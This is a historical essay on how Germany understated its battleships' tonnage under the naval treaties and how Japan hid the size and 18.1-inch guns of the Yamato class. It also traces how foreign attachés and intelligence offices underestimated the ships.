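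Raeder did not dispute the breach, but he testified that the navy had not originally meant to enlarge the ships. With so few battleships, it wanted each to be as hard to sink as possible, and the extra bulkheads this required added weight during construction. He also blamed the designers, who had built no heavy warships for a long time.

Growth during construction is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because the memorandum also lists the "H" class, which the navy was still planning. It gives the real figure of 56,200 tons beside two alternatives to notify, either 46,850 tons with a draught of 8.40 metres or 45,000 tons with a draught of 8.15 metres. Planners seem to have chosen a false tonnage and then worked out the draught to match.

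### How large an excess could pass

| Ship | Declared or permitted tons | Real tons | Excess | When foreigners knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mogami* | 8,500 | 9,500 (paper design) to 11,169 ("normal", as built) | 12 to 31% | 1942, from photographs of a wreck |
| *Gorizia* | 10,000 | 11,683 | 17% | 1936, in a British dock |
| *Scharnhorst* | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% | 1945, from German files |
| *Bismarck* | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% | 1945, from German files |

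NavWeaps gives the *Bismarck* a standard displacement of 41,673 tons, almost the same as the memorandum's figure. The technical table on the Battleship Bismarck Website gives a higher figure of about 43,300 long tons, which would put the ship 24 percent over the limit.

In these cases, observers who could see the whole ship missed an excess of 10 to 20 percent, and for the *Mogami* it may have been more. The list is short and contains only breaches that eventually came out. The two German breaches became certain because the Allies won the war and captured the navy's files, so there may well have been others.

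A navy could hide only so much about a ship once its hull was visible. In 1934 Germany was planning the *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* while Versailles still limited its warships to 10,000 tons. At Nuremberg, Raeder's lawyer asked whether he had realised that every expert in a foreign admiralty would see that 10,000 tons had become 26,000 as soon as the ship sailed. "Yes, of course," Raeder answered. He had wanted to announce the ships as late as possible, partly to avoid disturbing the negotiations with Britain. According to Papers Past's *Naval Strength*, British newspapers reported in July 1935, once Germany had begun to send Britain and others its building details, that two 26,000-ton ships had been "masquerading" as 10,000-tonners for over a year.

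The number and type of ships were easier to learn than their tonnage. In November 1937 the journalist Hector Bywater listed the fleet Germany would have when it finished its current construction. Papers Past's *German Navy* reproduces the list, which includes two battleships with 15-inch guns and two with 11-inch guns. The list was right about the number of ships and their guns, but gave false tonnages for both pairs. However, Bywater had taken it from a German naval annual, so it is better evidence of what Germany was willing to publish than of what outsiders could discover.

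The count was not always reliable either. The Americans listed the Mogami class as light cruisers after they had become heavy cruisers. The Nuremberg judgment on PHDN quotes two German historians who thought that submarines were probably where Germany had kept to the agreement least.

### What governments did when they suspected a breach

Britain did little about the *Bismarck*. The article on Weapons and Warfare attributes this to the government's wish to appease Hitler and to the cost of the larger ships it might have had to build if it had concluded that Germany was cheating. In December 1936 Captain Troubridge, the British naval attaché in Berlin, predicted that the naval agreement would "unquestionably go the same way as other agreements" when the time was ripe. The Director of Naval Intelligence saw that sentence, but the Foreign Office did not receive it, possibly because the ambassador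 thought an attaché should keep to naval matters.

A better reason for restraint was that the 1935 agreement mainly limited the size of the whole fleet, and Germany seems to have kept within that limit in battleships. The ships were stronger than Germany had declared, but its allowance was 183,750 tons, 35 percent of the 525,000 that Britain had under the Washington Treaty. The two Bismarcks and the two Scharnhorsts came to 146,000 tons at their real weight, and Germany's three smaller armoured ships added another 30,000 at their declared weight. Raeder testified that the navy did not exceed the total before the war, and these figures roughly support him.

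If the British government cared chiefly about the ratio, making an accusation it could not prove would have put that ratio at risk. Historians disagree about how passive Britain was. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* describes Maiolo's 1998 book on the Royal Navy and Nazi Germany as revising the usual story of British "decline" and "retreat" and showing Hitler playing into British hands by ignoring his naval staff.

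Germany could also have exceeded the limits legally. The 1937 agreement had an escalator clause like the London treaty's, and it also let a party exceed the limits if its own security required it and it notified the other. Germany could have declared a 41,700-ton ship on these grounds, but Britain would then have learned the real size while it was still designing its own battleships. Germany hid the size, the King George V class kept its 14-inch guns, and until after the war the British believed that the German ships were about the same size as theirs.

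The British had a measurement of the *Gorizia*, not just a suspicion, but they do not seem to have raised the matter publicly. A protest would have had little force, because the Washington Treaty had only months left to run and Italy had already refused to sign its successor.

Britain's position on the *Bismarck* weakened over time. In 1938 the parties to the London treaty used the escalator clause to raise the battleship limit to 45,000 tons, mainly because of rumours about Japan, so the *Bismarck*'s real size no longer exceeded the limit that Britain itself observed. In the spring of 1939, a few weeks after Britain guaranteed Poland's security, Hitler denounced the naval agreement. The *Bismarck* was then afloat at Hamburg and more than a year from completion.

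## How did Japan hide the Yamato class?

After 1936, Japan had no obligation to give other countries figures for its battleships, so it could stay silent about the Yamato class. Germany, by contrast, had promised Britain figures for the *Bismarck* and had to send false ones. The Japanese navy tried to keep foreigners from learning the size, guns and cost of the two Yamato-class battleships. It also tried to stop people from seeing the hulls at the yards that built them.

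### The real figures

The Japanese armed forces burned great quantities of documents at the end of the war. Much of what historians know about the Yamato class therefore comes from people's memories. Soon after the war, Masataka Chihaya, a former naval officer, wrote two short essays about the ships, using information from the navy's former shipbuilders. *The Pacific War Papers* (Goldstein and Dillon, 2004) includes both. Chihaya warned that he knew little about shipbuilding himself, and one essay gives the beam as 35.9 metres while the other gives the correct figure, 38.9 metres.

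The *Yamato* was 256 metres (840 feet) long at the waterline and 38.9 metres (128 feet) wide, and she drew 10.4 metres (34 feet) in trial condition. Chihaya puts her displacement in that condition at 69,100 metric tons, including 4,210 tons of fuel oil and 212 tons of reserve boiler water. Subtracting these gives a standard displacement of 64,678 metric tons, or about 63,700 long tons. The usual figure is about 64,000, almost twice the old treaty limit. Her nine 46 cm (18.1-inch) guns, mounted in three turrets, could each fire a 1,460-kilogram shell about 42 kilometres.

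Japan had little hope of building as many battleships as the United States, so its navy wanted guns that would outrange American ones. American battleships had to fit through the locks of the Panama Canal, which Chihaya gives as 33.3 metres wide. The Japanese navy calculated that if the Americans replied with a ship of that width and about ten 18-inch guns, it would displace 63,000 tons and make less than 23 knots. The navy had most reason to hide the Yamato class's beam and gun calibre, because an American designer who knew both could have seen what he had to beat.

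The beam also accounted for much of the ship's weight. Chihaya compares the plan of July 1936 with earlier Japanese designs:

| Ship | Displacement (tons) | Length (m) | Beam (m) | Draught (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nagato*, completed 1920 | 34,000 | 212 | 29.0 | 9.15 |
| *Akagi*, as first designed | 41,000 | 250 | 32.1 | 9.45 |
| *Kii*, designed 1920, never built | 47,500 | 259 | 32.4 | 9.68 |
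| *Yamato*, plan of July 1936 | 65,200 | 253 | 38.9 | 10.4 |

The *Yamato* was 6 metres shorter than the *Kii* but 17,700 tons heavier, so an observer who learned only her length would have badly underestimated her displacement. With the 33-metre beam of the *North Carolina* and the same length, draught and fullness, she would have displaced about 55,300 tons, almost 10,000 tons less.

### From sketch to launch

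Sources date the start of the design anywhere from 1929 to 1935 and its completion to 1935, 1936 or 1937. Most of the disagreement arises because they date different steps in the process.

*Yamato class genesis* (Warship Projects, 2018), an enthusiast's study that draws on the papers of the naval architect Yuzuru Hiraga, traces the ships to a sketch he made on his own initiative in September 1929. It showed a 62,000-ton battleship with nine 45 cm guns. Official work began in 1934, and from April designers studied 46 cm and 51 cm guns and their mountings. *Les cuirassés de la classe “Yamato”*, an article in the French naval magazine Navires et Histoire des Marines du Monde, dates the Naval General Staff's decision to August and describes a design group of six under the naval architect Keiji Fukuda. In October the staff issued a formal requirement for at least eight 46 cm guns, a speed of 30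 knots, and armour that would stop 46 cm shells fired from 20 to 35 kilometres away.

Fukuda's first official plan, in March 1935, was for a ship of 69,500 tons and 294 metres, and Warship Projects notes that no existing naval facility could have handled a ship of that size. The designers then looked for something smaller. Navypedia, a reference site on warships, counts 24 designs of between 49,000 and 68,000 tons and suggests that the navy had settled the main features by October 1935. Chihaya dates the decision to July 1936. Both dates are probably right, since the staff could have settled the guns and speed in 1935 and the complete plan nine months later.

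That plan used diesel engines for part of the power. Similar engines in other ships then turned out to have serious faults, and in November 1936 the navy changed to steam turbines alone. The revised design was ready in March 1937, and the navy ordered the *Yamato* the same month.

The naval yard at Kure laid the *Yamato*'s keel on 4 November 1937 and floated the hull on 8 August 1940. Mitsubishi laid down the *Musashi* at Nagasaki on 29 March 1938 and launched her on 1 November 1940. The *Yamato* entered service on 16 December 1941 and the *Musashi* on 5 August 1942. In 1940 the navy also began a third ship at Yokosuka, which it later converted into the aircraft carrier *Shinano*, and a fourth at Kure, which it abandoned.

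### Did the ships break a treaty?

The Yamato class did not violate the tonnage limits of the naval treaties, though later writers sometimes say it broke the treaties. The limits had lapsed ten months before Kure laid the first keel and almost fifteen months before Nagasaki laid the second. Japan's silence about the ships was also lawful.

The work of 1934 to 1936, which consisted of plans, calculations, model tests, and design studies of guns and mountings, is harder to judge because Japan was still a party to both earlier treaties. Japan was certainly preparing to exceed the limits, but the Washington Treaty limited only the ships that a party built or acquired and the guns those ships carried. It did not forbid designing larger ships or guns. The parties could have banned preparations, as they did for merchant ships. Article XIV prohibited preparing merchant ships in peacetime for conversion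 into warships, except by strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches.

Other navies also designed battleships during the building holiday. Britain must have done so, because it laid down the *King George V* the day after the holiday ended, but that ship, unlike the *Yamato* class, was within the old limits.

Chihaya gives the treaty ban on guns above 16 inches as one reason for keeping the 46 cm gun secret. This reason could have applied only until the end of 1936, and even before then the treaty banned the gun only on ships. More convincingly, he also argues that the navy would have lost its expected advantage in a gun duel with the Americans if even a hint of the gun had got out.

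Japan's diplomatic assurances are harder to defend. Ambassador Saito's note of December 1934 denied any wish for naval aggrandisement, two months after the Naval General Staff had asked for a battleship with at least eight 46 cm guns. When the Japanese delegation proposed its common upper limit in London a year later, the navy had already chosen the main features of the largest battleship in the world, if Navypedia is right. Neither the note nor the proposal broke a treaty article, but a foreign government that believed the assurance would have been misled about what Japan planned to do as soon as the limits ended.

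### The cost and the guns on paper

Pyke records that the naval budget included fictitious destroyers. Their funding covered part of the battleships' cost, so the navy could list each battleship at less than its real cost. The navy was building many destroyers at several yards, so an outsider was unlikely to notice if a few never appeared.

This hid the price of the ships, and through the price their size, but not the total spending, which the Diet still had to approve. An observer who compared the destroyers budgeted with those launched could eventually have found some missing. That would have required several years of records, and by then the battleships would have been well advanced. The observer might also have attributed the gap to an ordinary delay.

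The Yamato class's guns had a 46 cm bore, but their official designation was the 45-calibre Type 94 40 cm gun. "Type 94" correctly gave the year as 1934, which was 2594 in Japan's imperial calendar. According to NavWeaps, the Japanese always called the guns the "special type 40 cm" as deliberate disinformation. The navy also forbade anyone to write down the 46 cm figure, according to Warship Projects.

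A false name for the gun could mislead anyone who saw only documents, including clerks, suppliers and foreign codebreakers. It also let papers about the gun circulate in the navy and the yards without revealing its calibre. It could not fool someone who was able to measure the gun. "45-calibre" means that the barrel is 45 times as long as its bore is wide, so a 46 cm gun is 20.7 metres long and a 41 cm gun about 18.5. Nobody looking across a harbour could have seen the 5 cm difference at the muzzle, but the difference of more than two metres in length would have been obvious in a workshop, and perhaps in a good photograph.

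In 1934 and 1935 the designers also considered a barrel of 50 calibres, which would have been 23 metres long. According to NavWeaps, it would have fired the same shell 2,600 metres farther. They kept the shorter barrel because they did not think the extra power justified the weight.

The navy gave people only the information they needed for their work. During construction, the *Musashi* was called "Battleship No. 2" and the third ship "Warship No. 110". The workmen at Nagasaki had to swear an oath of secrecy. Such rules can keep a large workforce from learning the gun calibre or the total displacement, which riveters don't need to know, but thousands of people will still know that they are building a very large warship.

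Warship Projects describes how the navy rebuilt the old *Hiei* with parts intended for the new battleships, to test their tower-shaped superstructure and fire-control equipment. The American attaché reported the *Hiei*'s rearmament in April 1940, eighteen months before the *Yamato* ran her trials. A foreign officer who saw the *Hiei* that month saw a tower similar to the *Yamato*'s, although he had no reason to know it.

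### The dock at Kure

Kure was the easier of the two yards to hide from view because it belonged to the navy and the Yamato was built in a dock, with the lower part of the hull below ground level. The yard had to deepen the dock by a metre to fit the ship and install gantry cranes that could lift up to 350 tonnes. The navy roofed part of the dock and fenced it off, and trains passing the yard had their windows covered.

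The fences hid the hull from people on the ground, and the covered windows kept ordinary travellers from seeing it and talking about it. The roof blocked some of the view from above. Even a partial roof makes a ship hard to measure, because an observer needs to see both the bow and the stern to judge the length, and both sides to judge the beam. These measures did not hide the cranes, which must have stood well above any fence, and a crane that can lift 350 tonnes suggests very heavy guns or armour.

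Japan's general closure of its yards in 1937 probably helped hide the ships as much as the fences did. The American attaché met restrictions at every naval establishment that year, so he could not tell from the restrictions at Kure that the yard was special.

The launch was also easy to hide. Chihaya writes that the ships built in docks posed little difficulty, because the yard only had to let in water until they floated. This required no crowd and made no wave.

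Afterwards the *Yamato* lay afloat for sixteen months while the yard installed her guns and upper works. In October 1941 she ran trials at sea, where no screen could cover her. The navy still wanted to conceal her characteristics, so it held an unusually plain ceremony when she entered service that December, a little over a week after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### The slipway at Nagasaki

Mitsubishi's yard was in a commercial port, with a city around it and foreign consulates nearby. The *Musashi* was built on a slipway, so the whole hull was above ground and rose higher as work went on.

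The builders hung a 408-tonne curtain of hemp rope around the slipway. Rope was presumably better than solid sheeting because it let some wind through. A new warehouse on the waterfront blocked the view from the American consulate.

The warehouse was probably the cleverer idea, because warehouses are ordinary in a port. The rope curtain hid the hull's length and beam and the progress of the work, but it was as tall as a battleship and drew attention. Anyone in Nagasaki, including a foreign consul, could tell there was something behind it.

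### The launch of the *Musashi*

A slipway launch is hard to hide and, for a ship of this size, dangerous. As the hull slides into the water stern first, the stern begins to float while the bow is still on the slipway, and a large part of the weight briefly rests on the forward end of the cradle that carries the ship. Chihaya puts this load at 7,488 tons for the *Musashi*, compared with 2,000 for the battleship *Kaga* in 1921. The *Musashi* weighed 33,384 tons at launch and was probably the heaviest warship launched from a slipway up to that time. Chihaya calls the weight a world record, but his own table lists the British liner *Queen Mary* at 36,700 tons.

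To save weight, the builders launched the hull without its armoured deck. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Yamato* reproduces a passage from the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings* in which a Japanese naval designer explained the method in 1953. The decks above should have rested on the armour, so the yard supported them with temporary bulkheads and replaced these with armour plates after the launch. The sliding platform under the hull had bolts running through 4 metres of Douglas fir, and drilling the holes straight was so difficult that the platform took two years to assemble.

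The designer also describes how the yard kept the launch secret. On the afternoon before, it closed every entrance to the slipway without warning and cut communications with the outside. The workers learned the hour of the launch only then. They worked through the night, and the *Musashi* went into the water early the next morning with little ceremony. Guards kept people from watching, especially on the shore opposite the yard. The authorities also held a citywide air-raid drill that day, which kept residents in their homes.

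Nagasaki harbour is narrow, so the builders attached 570 tonnes of chain to the sides of the hull to slow it. The ship stopped one metre beyond the 220 metres they had calculated. The launch raised a 1.2-metre wave that ran through the harbour and up the local rivers, capsizing small fishing boats and flooding houses. Some of the flooded houses were the homes of people who had stayed indoors for the drill and had not seen the ship.

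The drill and the guards hid the launch and the shape of the hull as it slid into the water. But the wave was evidence that something enormous had entered the harbour, and the *Musashi* no longer had the curtain that had covered her on the slipway. She still needed almost two years of fitting out.

### Labour and delay

The yards had to do a great deal of extra work to hide the ships. They built screens, fences and part of a roof, guarded the sites, and carried out a launch overnight with men who had just been told about it. Nobody seems to have published a total for this work in yen or working days.

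Most of the other extra work would have been necessary even without secrecy because the ships were so large. Mitsubishi reinforced its slipway, enlarged the nearby workshops and built two floating cranes. The navy built a large dry dock at Sasebo to take the *Musashi*. Kure manufactured the guns, so the navy built a special transport, the *Kashino*, to carry the turrets to Nagasaki one at a time.

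According to Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020), the freighter *Kashino* ran aground during her trials, which delayed her entry into service and then the *Musashi*'s construction by at least two months. Later the navy altered the *Musashi* to serve as the fleet's flagship, which took another two months, but secrecy caused neither delay. The *Kashino* was also a new risk to secrecy. Her hull was unusually broad for a freighter of her size, because it had to hold the turrets and the huge armoured cylinders on which they stood. An observer who noticed her sailing from Kure to Nagasaki could have wondered what cargo needed such a ship.

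The concealment does not seem to have slowed work on the hulls much either. Kure floated the *Yamato* in 33 months, and Nagasaki launched the *Musashi* in 31. The New York Navy Yard, which had no such screens, needed 32 months to launch the *North Carolina*, a ship little more than half as heavy. The comparison is rough, because the yards had different methods and numbers of workers, and the *Musashi* was launched without her armoured deck. But if the curtains and guards had delayed the work by many months, the Japanese hulls should have taken noticeably longer. The *Yamato* entered service months ahead of schedule, and Chihaya writes that the *Musashi*'s construction went nearly according to plan.

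## What did foreign governments and the press believe about the ships?

Most foreign estimates made before the *Yamato* entered service put her class at 35,000 to 50,000 tons with 16-inch guns. The ships actually displaced 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. Foreign officers did learn early that Japan was building the ships, and roughly how many.

### Rumours before the first keel

In 1936, when the Japanese navy was still choosing between designs, the American naval attaché in Tokyo, Captain Fred Rogers, reported that Japan had plans for warships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons. NavWeaps takes this from *Combined Fleet Decoded*, John Prados's history of naval intelligence in the Pacific War. Rogers also quoted the navy minister, Osami Nagano, who had told the Diet in secret testimony that without treaties Japan could build ships suited to its own needs and would not have to match its rivals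 in numbers. The Yamato class was based on essentially the same reasoning.

A wilder rumour appeared in May, when a *Manchester Guardian* diarist described a proposal for a 55,000-ton ship with 21-inch guns (*Naval Monster*, Papers Past). In December Grew (1936), the American ambassador in Tokyo, cabled that the naval attachés there thought Japan might build one or more battleships of up to 50,000 tons, with guns of 16 inches or larger. His British colleague had told him in confidence that the Japanese navy was testing 18-inch guns, probably on specially built monitors (small ships with very heavy guns).

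The British had the calibre nearly right, but they are very unlikely to have heard about a real test of the *Yamato*'s gun. According to NavWeaps, the factory finished the first one only in March 1938, and the navy tested it at a proving ground on land. Someone may have heard about the design studies, or about the 18-inch guns considered for an earlier class that Japan never built.

In March 1937, the month the Japanese navy ordered the *Yamato*, a Washington newspaper reported persistent rumours among American naval officers of one or two 45,000-ton "floating fortresses" with 18-inch guns (reprinted in U.S. Naval Institute's *United States*, 1937). The correct calibre was in print eight months before Kure laid the keel, but it then largely disappeared from the estimates until 1943.

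### The figures from Italy

On 7 November 1937, three days after the keel-laying at Kure, the Rome newspaper *Giornale d'Italia* published what it said was the new Japanese programme. It listed three battleships of 46,000 tons with 16-inch guns, five aircraft carriers, seven light cruisers, 43 destroyers and eight submarines, though Japan had laid down only one battleship by then. Officials in Washington were inclined to believe the list because it agreed with the little they knew, according to a cable in the Hawke's Bay Herald-Tribune's *46,000-Ton Battleships* (1937). Italy had just joined Japan and Germany in the Anti-Comintern Pact, so a semi-official Italian paper might well have had good information.

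American reports kept giving the same figures as the Italian list. In December the *Christian Science Monitor*'s Washington correspondent described them as unofficial information that officials increasingly believed, and reported that each battleship would have twelve 16-inch guns (*A Bigger Navy*, Papers Past). In April 1938 the press reported that the Navy Department had "learned" of a Japanese programme. *Hit-and-Run Fleet* (Papers Past) lists the same three battleships, five carriers, seven light cruisers, 43 destroyers and eight submarines. The Americans may have confirmed the list independently, but it seems more likely that they were repeating it. If so, an official who read all three reports could have mistaken one source for three.

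### The survey of January 1938

Rogers's successor in Tokyo, Captain Harold Bemis, did not believe the Italian figures. He thought Japan had laid down two capital ships of not much more than 35,000 tons. According to Pyke, persistent reports from abroad led Bemis to review all the available information and collect the opinions of the other foreign attachés, and he reported the result on 20 January 1938.

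The British, French and German attachés each estimated 45,000 tons. The Italian said 46,000, with a possible increase to 50,000, and the Soviet attaché thought the ships would barely exceed 35,000. Most seem to have expected twelve 16-inch guns. They had considered an 18-inch gun, but the Italian believed one had failed in testing when its powder chamber burst. The Soviet attaché thought Japan could not machine such a gun without importing the equipment, although he correctly identified where the navy was developing it.

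Despite his own doubts, Bemis reported the majority view that Japan was building two battleships with 16-inch guns, "of considerably greater tonnage than 35,000 tons", and planned a third and possibly a fourth. His count was close. Only the *Yamato* was under construction at the time, but Japan laid three more keels by the end of 1940.

The agreement on tonnage is weaker evidence, because the attachés talked to one another and read the same newspapers, and their figures were close to the one published in Rome two months before. Britain, France and the United States were also acting on reports of 46,000 tons when they asked Japan about its building plans in February, according to Time.

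According to a *New York Times* dispatch summarised in Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*, officials in Washington were convinced in early February that Japan was building or planning one or two 43,000-ton battleships "largely for show purposes", and they worried more about its fast cruisers. But on 8 March the Secretary of State, Hull (1938), cabled London that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship over the limits. A few days later he proposed telling the other treaty powers that Japan's refusal to give information left "no alternative" to accepting the reports.

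### The welding lights at Nagasaki

The British assistant naval attaché made the best physical observation when he visited Nagasaki. He told the Americans what he had seen, and they reported it on 16 January 1939. The rope curtain hid the hull, but he could see the welders' lights through it, and from them he estimated that the ship was more than 720 feet long. He also knew that Mitsubishi had recently enlarged and strengthened the slipway, and concluded that the ship must be "extra large and heavy". The secrecy was another clue, since the yard kept a sick workman's job open rather than bring in a stranger.

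The *Musashi* was about 840 feet long at the waterline, so the estimate of 720 feet was correct as a minimum. Welding lights show only where men are working, and the ends of the hull may not have been under construction ten months after the keel-laying. Someone who took 720 feet as the actual length would have been badly wrong about the ship's weight.

The following calculation is only an illustration, and Pyke does not describe the attachés doing anything like it. If two hulls have the same shape, their weights differ by the cube of the difference in length, because beam and draught change in the same proportion:

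(720 ÷ 840)³ ≈ 0.63

A ship shaped like the *Yamato* but 720 feet long would weigh 37 percent less. It would displace about 44,000 tons in trial condition instead of roughly 70,000, and about 40,300 by the treaty measure instead of 64,000.

The 720-foot ship would also have a beam of about 109 feet instead of nearly 128, making her almost exactly the length and width of the *North Carolina*. Those dimensions would not have seemed odd to an American officer. A wartime American estimate gave the *Yamato* the right length but a beam of 110 feet. With the correct draught, that error lowers the calculated weight by about 14 percent, to about 55,000 tons. This reduction can't be added to the 37 percent for the 720-foot ship, because that figure already includes the narrower beam.

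On 1 March 1939 two members of the House of Commons asked whether the Admiralty had any information about Japanese battleships of 40,000 to 45,000 tons. The Admiralty answered no, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates. But one of its own officers had reported a very large ship at Nagasaki weeks earlier, so the government's answers to Parliament were evidently a poor guide to what the navy suspected. The Admiralty may have reasoned that the officer had estimated the ship's length and not its tonnage, or it may have wanted to protect him.

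### Denials and new estimates

In June 1939 Hanson Baldwin, the naval correspondent of the *New York Times*, sought a statement from Japan that it was not building battleships of 45,000 tons or more. He opposed American plans for very large battleships. The Navy Ministry would neither confirm nor deny that it was building such ships. The paper's Tokyo correspondent heard that some officers were willing to state in writing that Japan was not building "super-battleships" and never would, but that the navy minister had overruled them. On another occasion a spokesman denied that Japan was building ships "of 40,000 or 45,000 tons", and an admiral who was present could not hide a smile. The denial was literally true because the ships were about 20,000 tons heavier.

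By this time the press took the ships' existence for granted. In December 1938 the newspaper survey *Nations' Armaments Race* (Papers Past) credited Japan with four new battleships of over 40,000 tons, each with eight or nine 16-inch guns. A *Time* article treated it as long established that Japan was building three or four battleships, each 7,000 to 12,000 tons heavier than the largest American one, which would make them about 40,000 to 45,000 tons.

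The American attaché reported in July 1939 that Nagasaki was building one large ship, and possibly two. Nobody seems to have made a comparable observation at Kure, where the *Yamato* was in dock. In October the attaché raised his estimate of the ships' size from about 35,000 tons to between 40,000 and 43,000, with twelve 16-inch guns. He also reported that Japan was building eight capital ships when it was building two, a much larger error in the count than Bemis had made in January 1938.

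The estimated number of ships was right again by November 1941, when the attaché reported that Japan had recently commissioned a 40,000-ton battleship and would commission another at the end of the year, each with nine 16-inch guns, according to Warships Research's *Japan intended to launch two battleships in 1941* (2024). He was a few weeks early for the *Yamato* and about seven months early for the *Musashi*. He also had the number of guns right, but the *Yamato* was 60 percent heavier than he thought. Foreign officers who could see the whole of the *Bismarck* or the *Gorizia* had failed to notice that the ship was over its declared weight, but by less than 20 percent.

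### When did the Americans learn of the 18.1-inch guns?

NavWeaps disputes the claim, made by some authors, that the Americans knew nothing definite about the ships until they occupied Japan and captured the construction records. It gives a chronology, drawn mainly from Prados, in which the evidence arrived piecemeal and different offices drew different conclusions from it.

In August 1942 American forces captured a document on Tulagi, in the Solomon Islands, that included a crude plan of the ship showing nine guns. In October ONI estimated 35,000 tons and nine 16-inch guns, less than the attaché had reported before the war. In the spring of 1943 the Pacific Fleet's intelligence staff listed the guns as 17.7-inch, which was close to the truth, but Prados does not explain where the figure came from. In July a captured airman revealed that Japan was converting the third ship, the *Shinano*,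 into a carrier of 50,000 tons. ONI thought this too large and suggested 30,000.

In October 1943 the Americans intercepted a message about "special type 40 cm" ammunition. The false label strengthened their mistaken belief that the *Yamato* class carried 16-inch guns. Interception had corrected their estimate of the *Nagato*'s speed in 1936, but this time it misled them because the sender used the false label.

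On 4 February 1944 two American aircraft photographed the Japanese base at Truk, in the central Pacific, and one picture showed a Yamato-class ship. Photo interpreters at Pearl Harbor concluded that she had 18-inch guns, and ship designers whom ONI consulted calculated that a ship with nine such guns had to displace at least 60,000 tons. In June the Americans captured Mitsuharu Noda, who had been a clerk to Admiral Yamamoto, the former commander of the Japanese fleet. Noda told his interrogator, Edwin Layton of the Pacific Fleet's intelligence staff, the jokes that Japanese sailors made about the "special type" label. Layton, who had firmly believed that the ships had 16-inch guns, changed his mind.

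The weekly magazine of the US Office of Naval Intelligence (ONI) dismissed the larger gun on 30 August and put the *Yamato* at 40,000 tons. ONI's handbook still listed nine 16-inch guns in December 1944, and gave the ship's displacement as 45,000 tons. *Jane's Fighting Ships* had also given 45,000 tons in September 1944, and *The Times* of London repeated the figure after American aircraft sank the *Yamato* in April 1945.

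Samuel Eliot Morison's official history of US naval operations states that intelligence officers in the Pacific had a good idea of the ships' size early in 1944. It also describes staff officers off Okinawa on 7 April 1945 reminding their colleagues that the *Yamato*'s 18.1-inch guns would outrange their own. Pyke infers from this that the Americans learned the calibre between December 1944 and April 1945. Morison published after the war and may have added the exact calibre in hindsight, but the officers' warning about range makes little sense unless they already believed the *Yamato* had bigger guns.

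The claim that nobody knew until the occupation is wrong. Pyke's dates fit ONI's official listings, but they are too late for the Pacific Fleet. Its intelligence staff had the photograph in February 1944 and a witness in June, when its leading sceptic accepted the larger gun.

| Date | Whose estimate | Ships | Tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | American attaché (Rogers) | not given | 45,000 to 55,000 (designs) | not given |
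| December 1936 | Attachés in Tokyo | one or more | up to 50,000 | 16-inch or larger |
| March 1937 | Rumours in Washington | 1 or 2 | 45,000 | 18-inch |
| November 1937 | *Giornale d'Italia* | 3 | 46,000 | 16-inch |
| January 1938 | British, French and German attachés | not given | 45,000 | probably twelve 16-inch |
| October 1939 | American attaché | 8 capital ships | 40,000 to 43,000 | twelve 16-inch |
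| November 1941 | American attaché | 2 | 40,000 | nine 16-inch |
| October 1942 | ONI | not given | 35,000 | nine 16-inch |
| February 1944 | Photo interpreters and ship designers | not given | at least 60,000 | 18-inch |
| December 1944 | ONI | not given | 45,000 | nine 16-inch |
| Actual | | 2 completed as battleships | about 64,000 | nine 18.1-inch |

### Why the estimates were too low

The highest pre-war tonnage estimates date from 1936, before construction began, and came from talk in Tokyo about Japan's plans. Their accuracy was probably partly luck, since the rumour of 21-inch guns dates from the same season. But once work had begun and the yards were closed to outsiders, foreign officers had hardly any new facts about the ships, and they filled the gaps with what they knew of their own navies.

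Historians call this mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival will build what one's own side would build. Fletcher Pratt openly argued that the Japanese would follow suit because the new American battleships would have 16-inch guns, and he called the rumour of anything larger "pretty clearly a liar". Pyke suspects that the same habit shaped the estimate of October 1939, because American designers were themselves moving towards twelve 16-inch guns. In February 1938 the press had described the US Navy's probable answer to Japan as a ship of 43,000 tons with twelve 16-inch guns, the top of the range the attaché later gave for the Japanese ships. But the influence could have run the other way, since the Americans were planning a reply to ships that newspapers had already reported to have twelve 16-inch guns.

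The estimated beam of 110 feet is a clearer case. When Roosevelt approved two 45,000-ton ships in March 1939, their announced beam was 108 feet so that they could fit through the Panama Canal, according to Papers Past's *Giant Warships*. Japan's ships didn't need to fit through the canal, so an estimate that assumed an American beam was bound to make them too light.

Many experts also thought that nobody could build the guns. Pratt believed that a turret with more than one 18-inch gun was technically impossible, and in 1941 Puleston called 45,000-ton Japanese ships with 18-inch guns "improbable". But the press reported in February 1938 that the US Navy already had designs for an 18-inch gun, so American ordnance officers cannot have thought such guns impossible to build.

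Doubts about Japanese industry made the rumours easier to dismiss, as with the Soviet attaché's remark about machining the gun. These doubts were partly justified, since Pyke finds that the Americans judged Japan's overall industrial weakness accurately, and the country could build very few such ships. But it was a mistake to infer that Japan could not build one extraordinary gun. Earlier historians, notably John Dower, blamed American errors about Japan largely on racism. Pyke thinks secrecy mattered more, because it forced analysts to fall back on their preconceptions. His explanation seems better for the Yamato class, since the European attachés in Tokyo misjudged the ships' size in much the same way as the Americans.

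But secrecy cannot explain the ship designers' misjudgment in February 1944. They had calculated that a ship with nine 18-inch guns would displace at least 60,000 tons, and the photograph from Truk suggested that Japan had built one. Yet they argued that such a ship would be impractical because of problems with stowage, propulsion, docking and navigation.

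## What did the secrecy gain Japan, and what did it cost?

The Japanese navy hid the size and guns of the Yamato class mainly to delay an American response. By one estimate the United States accounted for about 32 percent of world industrial production and Japan for 3.5 percent, and leading members of Congress had pledged to outbuild Japan three to one. The navy could not outbuild the United States, so it had long tried to make each Japanese ship stronger than its foreign equivalents. That advantage would last only until the United States built similar ships, which it could do in greater numbers.

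### The lead Japan hoped for

The Japanese navy counted on the Panama Canal's locks, because it had put an American ship that could use them and carry comparable guns at 63,000 tons. The lock chambers were 110 feet wide and 1,000 feet long. Suppose the ship had a beam of 108 feet, the *Yamato*'s draught of 34 feet and the *North Carolina*'s fullness of 0.593. Its length would have to be:

63,000 × 35 ÷ (108 × 34 × 0.593) ≈ 1,010 feet

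That is too long for the locks. The designers could shorten the ship by making the hull fuller, but it would then need more power to reach the same speed. The Americans would have had to accept a slow ship, smaller guns, or a battleship that could not use the canal.

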